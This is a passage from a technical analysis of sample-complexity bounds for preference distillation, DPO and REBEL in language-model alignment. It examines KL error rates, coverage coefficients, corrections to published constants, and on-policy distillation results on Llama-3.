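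The proof uses the identity for a different reason. A single value of −log u can be positive or negative, and it changes in direct proportion to a small error. But u − 1 − log u is never negative, and for small errors it is close to ½(log u)². Suppose the student gives the three toy responses probabilities of 0.700, 0.220 and 0.080:

| Response | Target | Student | −log u | u − 1 − log u | ½(log u)² |
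|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.665 | 0.700 | −0.0513 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| b | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.1076 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 |
| c | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.1178 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 |
| Average under the target | | | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

For larger errors, ½(log u)² can underestimate u − 1 − log u. But boundedness keeps u below e^(4B), and in that range u − 1 − log u is at most a constant times (log u)².

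The last step is to relate log u to Δ. They differ only by a constant for each prompt, which is determined by the requirement that the student's probabilities sum to one. Yun and colleagues show that the square of this constant, averaged over prompts, is at most the average of Δ² under π* times a factor that depends only on B. The KL is therefore at most a constant times the average of Δ² under π*, which the previous steps bounded by a multiple of (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

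### Where an extra square root comes from

Agarwal and colleagues had earlier bounded the same divergence for offline methods such as DPO and IPO. Their result has the form

KL(π* || π̂) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(C · ε/c) + (a term proportional to ε),

where ε is the amount by which the policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum and c measures the curvature of the loss. When ε is small, the square roots dominate. If ε falls as 1/n, the bound on KL falls only as 1/√n. Agarwal and colleagues treat ε as given and note that it typically falls as 1/√n, in which case their bound falls as n^(−1/4).

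The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average of log(π*/π̂) is at most its root mean square. This inequality is very loose when the errors are small. In the table above, the root mean square is 0.076, about 27 times the actual KL of 0.0029. Halving every error would halve the root mean square but reduce the KL to about a quarter. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as much data at a 1/√n rate, but ten times as much at a 1/n rate.

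Another way to see the problem is to write the divergence in terms of Δ:

KL(π* || π̂) = log(average of e^Δ) − (average of Δ), with both averages under π*.

If μ is the reference policy, the two terms in the example are 0.0302 and 0.0273, and the KL is the small difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues in effect bound each term separately, so their proof doesn't use the cancellation. The KL is about half the variance of Δ and never more than ½e^(4B) times that variance. This bound gives the 1/n rate directly, with smaller constants than the proof that uses u − 1 − log u, although they are still exponential in B.

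Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers more loss functions, and its curvature constant c explains why the squared loss was more stable than the logistic loss in their experiment. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the gap between winner and loser grows. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries with both losses. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. By the end of training, the average gap between log-ratios had reached 73 and the curvature had fallen to 0.0007. Training with the squared loss remained stable, with a gap of about 5 and a curvature of 2.

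These runs used win-or-lose labels. Preference distillation's soft labels set finite targets, so it should be less likely to leave the range in which the bound is useful. They also found that, with the squared loss, omitting π0 made the policy slightly but consistently worse. This finding is less favourable to preference distillation, which also omits π0 from its preference model.

### The printed constants

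Lemma 8 of *Beyond RLHF* proves the slope bound with a factor of ¼, as above, but the paper's theorem proofs use ½. The larger factor is wrong near log-odds of zero, because the slope at zero is exactly ¼. Using ¼ throughout makes the final bounds four times as large but does not change the rate.

Even this correction is rarely necessary. The proofs depend only on the smallest slope between −2γB and 2γB, which occurs at the two ends of the range. The factor ½ is valid there if 2γB is at least 0.88, and fails only if the bound keeps every preference probability between about 29% and 71%. In the toy target, a beats c 88% of the time, so the printed constant holds.

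Two other details leave the rate unchanged. The printed union bound mistakenly squares the number of disagreeing combinations, but its final expression is correct. The 4 in the teacher's error bound could be a 2, because the squared difference between two probabilities is at most twice their squared Hellinger distance.

### No gain on the same pairs

The PMLE method, which trains the policy on human labels without a teacher, has a bound of the same order. This is Theorem 4 of *Beyond RLHF*. The proof applies Step 1 to Π instead of ℛ, skips the student's disagreement with a teacher, and then continues in the same way. Apart from a common factor, the two explicit bounds are

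PMLE: C · log(|Π|/δ)/n

preference distillation: C · [log(2|Π|/δ) + 2 log(2|ℛ|/δ)]/n.

The distillation bound is slightly larger than PMLE's if the reward class is small, and about three times as large if the reward class is as large as Π. Upper bounds don't determine which method has the smaller error in a particular case, but these give no reason to expect distillation to help when both methods use the same pairs. All of the teacher's information about people's preferences comes from labels that PMLE could use directly.

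Preference distillation's large lead over PMLE in the summary experiments doesn't contradict this, because it trained there on fresh responses, which neither theorem covers.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from a fixed base policy can improve on the 1/n rate in general. They construct a set of nearly uniform targets over d responses and a base policy under which most of those responses are rare. For any such method, the expected forward KL on the hardest of these targets is at least a constant times the smaller of C/n and 1/d², which is C/n once n is large enough. This limit also applies to distillation, because scoring more responses with the same reward model adds no information about people's preferences. A method can therefore do better only by reducing the other factors in the bound, such as the coverage coefficient or the size of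 the class it searches.

### Gains from a better base model

Distillation can reduce both. Human labels are tied to the responses that people compared, but a reward model can score any response. Theorem 14 considers a teacher trained on labelled pairs from μ and a student trained on pairs from a different policy, π0, which covers the target better. The bound becomes

constant · (1/γ²) · [C₀ log(|Π|/δ) + C_ℛ log(|ℛ|/δ)]/n.

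C₀ measures how well π0 covers the target, for the difference between any two policies in Π. C_ℛ measures how well μ covers the target, but only for policies that the reward class can produce. The large policy class is now paired with the better sampling policy, π0, and the poor coverage of μ affects only the smaller reward class.

To compare the bounds, suppose an older model supplied the labelled pairs and gave a, b and c probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The largest ratio of target to older model is 0.665/0.02, so C is about 33 for an unrestricted policy class. For the reference policy, C₀ is at most 1.33. Suppose the reward class contains only rewards of the form w, 0 and −w, which gives a C_ℛ of 5.2. Finally, let log|Π| be 1,000 and log|ℛ| be 50, as might happen with many prompts of this kind. Ignoring δ and the common factor, and keeping the 2 that the proofs attach to the reward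 class, the bounds are:

| Method | Source of the student's pairs | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMLE | Older model, human labels | 33 × 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Preference distillation | Older model | 33 × (1,000 + 2 × 50) | 36,300 |
| Preference distillation | Reference policy | 1.33 × 1,000 + 2 × 5.2 × 50 | 1,850 |

By this measure, changing the source of the student's pairs reduces distillation's bound to about 1/18 of PMLE's. The gain depends on the teacher being easier to learn than the policy. If the reward class were as large as Π and had the same coverage coefficient of 33, distillation's bound would be 1,330 + 66,000 = 67,330, about twice PMLE's. Yun and colleagues assume that reward classes are much smaller than policy classes because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

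Developers could instead ask people to label pairs from the reference policy. PMLE's bound would then be 1,330, lower than any in the table. Distillation's advantage is that it needs no new labels.

Theorem 14 uses the same n for labelled and scored pairs, but scoring a pair costs far less than having a person label one. Step 2 holds for any number of scored pairs, and the student's disagreement with the teacher falls in inverse proportion to that number. With 100 times as many scored pairs as labelled ones, the student's term in the example falls from 1,330 to 13, and the total is 533. Almost all of this total is the teacher's error, which only more labels or a better reward model can reduce.

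The printed proof of Theorem 14 has a gap. Pairs from π0 show only how the errors vary among π0's responses, but the proof measures those errors from their average under μ. Two policies could agree on every pair from π0 and still appear to differ by a constant. The variance formula for the KL closes this gap, because a variance is the same whatever point we measure the errors from. We can then measure the student's disagreement with the teacher from its average under π0, and the teacher's own error from its average under μ. With C₀ defined in the same way, the stated rate holds.

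## What the bound says about real language models

The 1/n rate in the theorem for preference distillation omits a constant that depends on B, the most that a policy's log-probability for any response may differ from its average over responses from μ. For text, this constant is so large that the bound is useless at any realistic sample size.

### Bounded log-probabilities mean near-uniform policies

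For every policy in Π, including the target, the log-probabilities of all responses to a prompt lie in an interval of width 2B, so no response is more than e^(2B) times as likely as another. The average probability of N possible responses is 1/N, so each response's probability is within a factor of e^(2B) of 1/N.

In the summary experiments of *Beyond RLHF*, every summary has exactly 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the uniform probability of a summary is 50,000^(−53), or about e^(−573). Suppose the ideal model gives each token of a plausible summary a probability of about 0.37, so the whole summary has probability e^(−53). This is e^520 times the uniform probability, so B is at least 260. With a probability of 1/20 per token, B would still be at least 207. If B were 1, the ideal model would write almost random text. The true value of B is larger than these estimates because the interval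 must also include random strings, which a good model makes much less likely than the uniform policy does.

For large B, the published proof multiplies C · [log(2|Π|/δ) + 2 log(2|ℛ|/δ)]/n by about 2e^(8B + 4γB)/γ². At B = 260 and γ = 0.1, this multiplier is about 10^951. The KL divergence between two policies in Π cannot exceed 4B (1,040 here), so the theorem's bound is uninformative until n passes 10^948.

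### A setting with a small B

Yun and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with ten prompts and ten possible responses to each. They drew the target and reference logits from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, set γ to 0.5 and varied n from 32 to 65,536. All probabilities are then close to 0.1, and B is about 0.2 for a typical prompt and nearer 0.3 for the most extreme of the ten. With the corrected slope factor of ¼, the multiplier is about 810 at B = 0.2.

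Each prompt has nine free log-odds, for 90 in total. If we allow ten values for each of the log-odds, log|Π| is 207. With a reward class of the same size, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 510,000/n, or 7.8 at the largest sample size.

Standard large-sample theory predicts a much smaller error than the bound does. When the sampled and target distributions are both nearly uniform, the expected KL of a maximum-likelihood estimate is about the number of free parameters divided by γ²n. Here that is 360/n, or 0.0055 at n = 65,536, so the bound is about 1,400 times this estimate. The untrained reference policy has a KL of about 0.009 from the target, and n would have to reach 57 million for the bound to fall below that.

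### Measuring from the reference policy

Yun and colleagues acknowledge the exponential dependence on B and suggest that stronger assumptions about π0 could reduce it, but they leave this to future work. The natural change is to bound log(π/π0) instead of log π, as Kim and colleagues do. Before training, when π = π0, B can then be zero regardless of response length.

B must be much larger for trained models. The values of log(π/π0) lie in an interval of width 2B, which contains zero because both policies' probabilities sum to one, so no value can exceed 2B. KL(π || π0) is the average of these values over π's own responses, so it can't exceed 2B either. In the summary experiments, the students trained by preference distillation had measured KLs of 28.4 and 29.1, so B is at least 14.

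The table gives the multiplier for each case. The last column uses the variance formula for the KL in place of the end of the published proof. This change reduces the required factor from e^(8B) to e^(4B).

| Case | γ | B | Multiplier, published proof | Multiplier, variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-response setting | 0.5 | 0.2 | 810 | 210 |
| Summaries, measured from π0 | 0.1 | 14 | 10^53 | 10^30 |
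| Summaries, raw log-probabilities | 0.1 | 260 | 10^951 | 10^500 |

Measuring from π0 is a huge improvement, but the bound remains far out of reach.

### How much of the exponential is real

Part of the factor reflects a real danger, which is that a student can match the target on nearly all training pairs and still often give a response the target almost never gives. Suppose the target gives response c once in a million samples, while the student gives it half the time and halves the probability of everything else. The forward KL is 0.69. But the student's ratios among the other responses are correct, so the variance of its log-ratio error under the target is only 0.0002. If the training responses come from the target, c appears in about one pair in 500,000, and smaller datasets will probably contain no sign of the problem. If Π can include such students, the bound needs a larger factor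 to cover them, and B limits how extreme they can be.

The coverage coefficient C can also grow exponentially with R, the limit on the size of the policy's parameters. Kim and colleagues show that C is about e^R in the hard case they use to prove their lower bound for offline learning. In the worst case, no offline method can avoid this exponential dependence on R.

A third source is the flat end of the logistic function, which contributes e^(4γB). This is only about 270 at γ = 0.1 and B = 14. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The same dependence appears in the online learning bound of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which contains e^(2/β), or about 485 million at β = 0.1.

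However, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that an online learner can avoid this exponential scaling. If people compare each new response with a poor one, the new response nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Their algorithm therefore periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one. As long as a response scores no more than one point above the response it is compared with, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 times the reward range times its shortfall in win probability. The number of labels needed then grows polynomially with the reward range. This guarantee concerns expected reward and requires new preference labels throughout training.

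### Infinite classes and imperfect training

The theorem assumes a finite class Π, but a network with real-valued weights defines an infinite one. This premise is the easiest to fix. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the number of functions in the class with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. For a linear class with d parameters, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly as d log n, so the error term is about d log(n)/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. But d may be in the billions. Counting the possible settings of 2.8 billion 16-bit weights gives a log|Π| of about 31 billion, or 310,000 for each of 100,000 preference pairs. A useful bound would need a much smaller measure of the network's effective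 complexity.

The proof also requires the student to reach zero loss on every training pair. If training stops with an average Bernoulli KL of τ, the KL between teacher and student is about 2τ/γ² when preferences are nearly even and the sampled responses resemble the teacher's. At γ = 0.1, a τ of 0.001 means a teacher-student KL of 0.2. Longer training reduces this error, but more data does not, and may slow training down. For DPO with log-linear policies, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the optimisation error proportional to (1 − β/n)^t after t steps of gradient descent. With 100,000 pairs and β = 0.1, that bound takes a million steps to shrink by a factor of e.

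The KL penalty that developers add in practice also introduces error. In the ten-response setting, a weight of λ = 0.05 would pull the student's log-ratios about 29% of the way from the target back to the reference, no matter how large n is. This bias disappears only if λ shrinks as n grows.

### When the model classes are too small

Zero loss is impossible if no student in Π matches the teacher. The smallest achievable loss then replaces τ, and only a more capable student can lower it. Matching the teacher is demanding for a language model. To reproduce the teacher's preferences one token at a time, the student must in effect compute, at every step, the total weight exp(r/γ) gives to all possible continuations.

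The reward class may also not contain people's true reward function. With linear rewards, Nika and colleagues find that RLHF then has a constant extra error, proportional to the distance between the true reward and its best linear fit. DPO has a different extra error term, which shrinks as β falls, but a lower β also increases DPO's sampling error. Preference distillation also learns from a reward model, so the same limitation applies to it as to RLHF. Kim and colleagues find that their distillation rate slows from 1/n to 1/√n if the student's class cannot represent the reward model.

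### Dependent labels and cyclic preferences

The theorem assumes n independent labels, but annotators usually label many pairs each, and one person's judgements tend to err in the same direction. When estimating an average, survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 50 people each label 2,000 pairs and ρ is 0.01, the 100,000 labels are as informative as about 4,800 independent ones. More labels from the same 50 people could never raise this number above 5,000, but adding annotators would. If all annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, no amount of data from them will remove it from the target.

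The student's training pairs were not independent either, since Yun and colleagues ran about 8.5 passes over the same prompts in the summary experiments.

If preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, there is no true reward function for the theorem's estimate to converge to. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 73.1% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives each response the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This is wrong by about 23 percentage points on each pair, and more data makes the estimate of this fit more precise without reducing that error. The best fit also changes with how often each pair appears in the data, so it depends partly on who collected the data and how.

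### Pessimism

Yun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that pessimism could weaken the coverage requirement from a condition on the whole class Π to coverage of the target alone. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of responses with little data. This addresses the problem of the student that moves half its probability to c, because the method would lower c's estimated value for lack of evidence.

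Huang and colleagues achieve this with a small change to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, where z = π/π0, and their method, χPO, replaces it with β(z + log z). The extra term penalises the average of z over the policy's own responses, which also measures how poorly π0 covers the policy. If rewards span 2 points and β = 0.1, DPO's target can multiply a response's probability by up to 485 million, while χPO's target can multiply it by only about 21, up to a constant.

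Huang and colleagues bound how far the student's expected reward can fall short of that of any chosen policy. The bound depends on how well π0 covers that one policy, and it shrinks as 1/√n. It still contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, but this factor is only about 55 when R is 2. They also prove that adding KL(π0 || π) to the DPO loss, as Fisch and colleagues do in one of their baselines, gives no such guarantee unless the policy class is convex, an unrealistic assumption for language models. If preferences can be cyclic, covering a single policy is not enough for any algorithm to succeed.

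Zhao and colleagues' result on KL-regularised reward is closer to the 1/n theorem. They fit a reward model, subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about each response, and take the reference-tilted target of the penalised reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in the regularised objective J is of order D · log(covering number)/(βn), where D measures how well the data determine rewards on the target's responses. Since this shortfall is β times the reverse KL from student to target, the KL is of order D · log(covering number)/(β²n). This bound has the same form as the one for preference distillation, but without a separate factor exponential in B. They also extend the analysis to Bradley–Terry labels.

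Later work by the same group, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reverses the direction of the KL penalty. It proves a 1/n rate for reward minus a multiple of KL(π0 || π), again with coverage of only the optimal policy. For problems with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) compares one algorithm with and without pessimism. Both versions have fast rates, but only the pessimistic one avoids an explicit exponential dependence on the regularisation parameter and the number of steps.

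Coverage of a single policy can still be very poor. The average of π/π0 over a policy's own responses is at least e^KL, where KL is its divergence from π0. A policy with a KL of 28, like the distilled summarisers, therefore has a coverage coefficient of at least a trillion. With 100,000 pairs, the χPO guarantee is useful only for comparators whose KL is well below 11.5. D can be much smaller because it accounts for a reward model's ability to generalise between similar responses. If the reward is linear in d features and the target's responses have features like those in the data, D is about d. Any realistic guarantee for text will have to rely on this kind of generalisation.

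### What the rate still tells us

When its premises hold, the theorem shows that preference distillation has the right limit, since the error goes to zero for any finite B. But it is weaker evidence against degenerate solutions than the abstract of *Beyond RLHF* implies, because assuming a finite B already rules out every policy that gives a response zero probability. The finite targets of the soft labels protect better against degenerate solutions.

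The rate also describes how the error should fall once it is small, as the prediction of 360/n does in the ten-response setting. The error may fall in a similar way with text, but the theorem doesn't show how much data it would take to make the error that small.

The constant matters most when we use the bounds to compare methods. In the earlier example, taking the student's pairs from a better base model reduced the bound to about 1/18 of PMLE's, which is a small change next to a multiplier of 10^30. The mechanism is plausible, but the bounds can't show that it matters in practice.

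Yun and colleagues varied the sample size n only in the ten-response setting, and only for two reinforcement learning objectives. An experiment could use a small language model as the known target, simulate preferences, and run preference distillation at several sample sizes to check whether ten times the data cuts the KL to a tenth.

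## On-policy distillation with a fixed target

Coverage is fixed in the error bounds for preference distillation because every training pair comes from the same sampling policy μ. If a student trains on its own responses, its coverage changes as it learns. REBEL trains this way, but its reference changes every round, so the tilt towards high rewards compounds. Kim and colleagues also train the student on its own responses, but they keep the target fixed and prove how quickly the student approaches it.

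### One loss with two instances

For a pair of responses a and b, let t = r(x, a) − r(x, b) be the teacher's reward difference and let

s = β log[π(a | x)/π(b | x)] − β log[π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x)]

be the student's implicit reward difference, measured from some policy π_ref. The general distillation loss adds up ℓ(s, t) over the pairs, where ℓ can be any non-negative function that is zero only when s = t. The squared error (s − t)², with the latest policy π_k as π_ref, gives REBEL. The other instance is the Bernoulli KL from preference distillation,

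KL(Bernoulli(σ(t)) || Bernoulli(σ(s))).

The original preference distillation loss has no reference policy, so writing it in this form changes its target. With π0 as π_ref and β = 1, the toy student should give response a with probability 0.784, the reference-tilted target, rather than 0.665.

Kim and colleagues start from an expected-label loss that puts the teacher's distribution first, but their algorithm, as printed, puts the student's first. Both versions are zero only when s = t, so their theorem covers either, but a student that was confidently wrong would hardly learn from the student-first version. Suppose the teacher favours a by 1 and the student favours b by 8. The gradient with respect to s is −0.731 with the teacher first and only −0.003 with the student first, because the logistic function is almost flat at the student's value of s.

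### Two repairs to REBEL

The first repair, fixed regularisation, uses π0 as π_ref in every round. Only the sampled responses change.

The second, reward calibration, keeps the latest policy π_k as π_ref but subtracts the implicit reward that the student has already learned. The teacher's score becomes

r(x, y) − λ log[π_k(y | x)/π0(y | x)],

and the target stays the same if λ = β.

In the toy case with β = 1, an exact first round reaches the target policy, with implicit rewards of 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Under fixed regularisation, the target difference between a and b is still 1 in the second round. The student already matches it, so the loss is zero and the policy does not change. Under calibration, subtracting the implicit rewards from the scores 1, 0 and −1 leaves 0.550 for every response. All the reward differences are then zero, so the policy does not change here either.

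The repairs also correct a first round that stops short or goes too far:

| Implicit difference between a and b after round 1 | Change REBEL asks for | REBEL's total after round 2 | Change calibration asks for | Total with either repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that calibration improves stability because the target differences shrink as the student learns. But with the squared loss and λ = β, the terms containing π_k cancel, so calibration and fixed regularisation minimise the same function and have the same gradients. With the Bernoulli KL, their gradients differ. If the teacher's difference is 8 and the student has reached 4, the gradient is −0.018 under fixed regularisation. Calibration compares a remaining difference of 4 with a change of 0, which gives a gradient of −0.482. When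 the teacher strongly prefers one response and the student has only partly caught up, calibration therefore keeps the gradient from becoming close to zero.

λ determines the final target and β determines the size of each step, as in REBEL's summary runs, which already subtracted this term. For the squared loss, calibration is equivalent to using a geometric mixture of the current policy and the original reference as the new reference, with weight α = 1 − λ/β on the current policy. An α of 0 means a fixed reference, and an α of 1 means a fully updated one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies repeated IPO with this kind of mixture.

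### How coverage improves between rounds

Even when one exact round would reach the target, more rounds can help because a real first round fits only the pairs it sampled. Suppose response a has probability 2% under the sampling policy and 78% under the target. Only about 4% of sampled pairs then compare a with a different response. If the first update raises a's probability to 20%, that share rises to 32% in the next batch, so the student gets about eight times as much information about the most likely response under the target.

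Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. They let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient among all policies within a distance r of the target. It falls to 1 as r goes to zero. If the student starts a round at distance r, the error after the round is bounded as follows:

- with preference labels, (new error)² ≤ ξ · C(r)
- with reward scores, new error ≤ ξ · C(r)

Here ξ is inversely proportional to the batch size, apart from a logarithmic factor. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next error smaller still.

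For example, let the starting error be 3, let C(r) be e^(2r), and let ξ be 0.002 in both cases:

| Round | Error bound with labels | Error bound with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.0020 |

A learner that kept sampling from the first policy would have a coverage coefficient of 403 throughout. To match the bound in the last row, it would need a batch about 370 times as large with labels, or about 400 times as large with scores.

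The process needs a large enough batch to start. If ξ were 0.03, the first round with labels would give a bound of 3.5, which is worse than the starting error. A poor starting policy therefore still hurts on-policy training, but most of the harm occurs only once.

### Labels: on-policy DPO against offline learning

The earlier lower bound of order C/n applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound for on-policy DPO without C in its leading term, if each batch has at least about C pairs. They assume log-linear policies, meaning that log(π/π0) is a weighted sum of d known features, up to a constant for each prompt. They measure error as the distance between the learned and true weights, which are at most R in size.

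When βR is about 1, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² labels to reach an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of about R²/ε² or C labels, whichever is larger. If C = 400, R = 3 and ε = 0.05, the offline learner needs 160,000 labels and on-policy DPO needs about 15,000, ignoring constants.

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but only the factor multiplying C improves exponentially, from 1/ε² to log(1/ε). On-policy DPO still needs a total number of labels that grows as 1/ε², and the reduction in the example can't exceed a factor of C/R², or about 44. The constants are also large. With 1,000 features, β = 0.1 and R = 10, the bound on the squared error after one round is about 3 × 10^11/n even in the best case, before the coverage and logarithmic factors. Like the 1/n theorem in *Beyond RLHF*, the result is more useful for identifying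 a mechanism than for predicting how much data a language model needs.

The analysis also suggests how to divide a fixed number of samples among batches. If coverage worsens quickly with distance from the target, the first batch should be large because coverage is poor at the start, and the last should be large because precision requires many samples. The batches in between can be much smaller.

A second algorithm doesn't depend on coverage. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution computed before training, which spreads the samples so that no response's predicted reward is too uncertain. It then needs only two rounds, with a batch size of about dR²/ε². But computing the distribution requires a separate optimisation over all possible responses for every prompt, which is impossible for text without further approximations.

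A student trained on-policy can't learn from good responses it never produces. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun et al. (2026) divide DPO training into an early stage that benefits from diverse data and a later one that benefits from high-quality data. They tested this division on five models.

### The bound for reward distillation

For distillation, Kim and colleagues measure error by mean absolute deviation (MAD). For a function f of prompts and responses,

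MAD_π(f) = average over prompts and responses from π of |f(x, y) − (average of f(x, ·) under π)|.

Subtracting the average removes any term that depends only on the prompt. The function of interest is the student's error, f̂ − f*, where f̂ = log(π̂/π0) and f* = log(π*/π0).

Suppose the student's value for response a is too high by 1 and its other values are right. The MAD of this error is 0.338 under the toy target and 0.039 under a sampling policy that produces response a with probability 0.02. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the MAD under the target to the MAD under the sampling policy, over all differences between two functions in the class, so here it is at least 8.6. If the sampling policy instead produces response a with probability 0.2, the ratio for this error is 1.06.

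Theorem 5.1 assumes that the policy class contains both the target and the teacher's own reference-tilted policy. With n fresh pairs in each of K rounds, it states that, with high probability,

MAD_π*(f̂ − f*) ≤ 2 · max(ξ_n, R·η^K, ε_RM).

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, though the printed theorem omits it. The three terms are:

- **Sampling error.** ξ_n is proportional to R · P · log(Kn/δ)/(ηn), where R bounds the functions in the class, P measures the complexity of their pairwise differences, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
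- **Remaining initial error.** R·η^K shrinks by the factor η, a number between 0 and 1, with every round. A smaller η makes this term fall faster but requires larger batches.
- **Teacher error.** ε_RM is the MAD, under the target, of the difference between r/β and f*.

The batches must also be large enough to overcome the starting coverage, and C must grow in a regular way with distance.

As in the proof for preference distillation, a student that matches the teacher on all n sampled pairs can disagree with it on only a small fraction of new pairs, here roughly P/n. If two independent responses almost always have the same error, then the error is constant across nearly all responses, so its MAD is at most 8R times that fraction. Coverage converts this into a bound on the error under the target, and adding ε_RM accounts for the difference between teacher and truth. The earlier recursion then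 gives the result for K rounds.

This argument is the reason for using absolute deviation. If a student is wrong by at most R on a fraction q of responses and correct on the rest, its average absolute error is at most Rq, but its root-mean-square error can be as large as R√q. When q is of order 1/n, the average absolute error therefore shrinks at a rate of 1/n, while the root-mean-square error may shrink only at 1/√n.

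More rounds and larger batches can't reduce the third term. Suppose the teacher scores response a at 1.5 when its true reward is 1. Then ε_RM is 0.169, and a student that imitates the teacher perfectly produces a with probability 0.857 instead of 0.784. On-policy DPO has the same limitation if its labels come from a faulty judge.

### Why the two 1/n rates differ

*Beyond RLHF* also has a 1/n bound for distillation, but the two results count different things:

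| | *Beyond RLHF* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What n counts | Human comparisons | Pairs scored by the teacher in each round |
| Noise in those data | Random human choices | None |
| Measure of error | Forward KL | Mean absolute deviation of log-ratios |
| Effect of a small log-ratio error | Quadratic | Linear |
| Teacher's error | Shrinks as n grows | Stays at ε_RM |
| Target | Reference-free | Reference-tilted |

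KL is quadratic in small log-ratio errors, so a KL of order 1/n corresponds to a log-ratio error of order 1/√n. Ten times as many human comparisons would cut that error to about a third. The sampling term in Theorem 5.1 would shrink faster, to about a tenth with ten times as many scored pairs.

For log-linear policies, Kim and colleagues prove that KL is at most the squared distance between the weights, and that the distance itself is at most a constant times the MAD. If the teacher is perfect, a MAD of order 1/n then implies a KL of order 1/n². The linear case is easier than this rate suggests, because every noise-free score difference is an exact linear equation, so enough independent pairs determine all d weights with no sampling error.

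In a general class, a small MAD guarantees less. The earlier student, which gives response c half the time when the target almost never does, has a MAD of only 0.00003 but a forward KL of 0.69. If the log-ratios are bounded, the theorem still implies a KL of order 1/n, with a constant that can be exponential in R. Fresh sampling also helps here, because half the pairs in the next batch would compare c with another response.

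The faster rate also applies only to how well the student imitates the teacher. A teacher trained on m noisy human comparisons typically has a log-ratio error of order 1/√m, even if its model class is correct. The total error is then of the order of the larger of 1/n and 1/√m, and the teacher's error soon dominates because scored pairs are much cheaper than human labels. The proof of *Beyond RLHF* has the same split, in which the student's disagreement with the teacher falls as 1/n and the slower part comes from the human labels.

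### The case for moving the reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite advice to developers who want to maximise reward. The paper's example is a problem in which the starting model gives a best response with probability at least 1/6, but REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises. REINFORCE then needs exponentially many steps in 1/√ε to come within ε of the maximum reward. This happens even with exact gradients. Adding a KL penalty towards π0 does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward is too weak to stop the probability from collapsing.

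They address this by resetting the reference to the latest policy, as REBEL does, and using a strong penalty in each round. If every round comes close enough to its own target, then on most prompts the policy keeps giving best responses at least half as often as the starting model. For log-linear policies, they prove that REBEL needs only a polynomial number of samples and gradient steps when both responses come from the current policy.

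Huang and colleagues argue that the fixed-reference squared loss risks the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the KL-regularised objective. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns the path that REINFORCE takes, and methods with the same optimum can take different paths to it. For log-linear policies, the squared loss on each batch is a convex quadratic whichever reference it uses. Their stronger argument is that maximising reward requires a very small β, which puts the target far from π0 and makes it hard to reach in one step.

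Calibration can take small steps from the latest policy while keeping a fixed target if λ is smaller than β. In the toy case with β = 4 and λ = 1, exact rounds raise the probability of a from 0.500 to 0.585, 0.643 and then 0.684. The probability converges to 0.784, its value under the reference-tilted target.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) objects to resetting the reference to the current policy because, if noisy preferences have distorted that policy, the distortion carries into the next objective. Calibration also answers this objection. It measures how far the policy has already moved from π0, so later rounds can correct the error.

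### What the Llama-3 experiments support

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the reward model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent, on which the starting model scored 31.97. The offline runs used three epochs for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
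|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| Preference distillation, fixed reference | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

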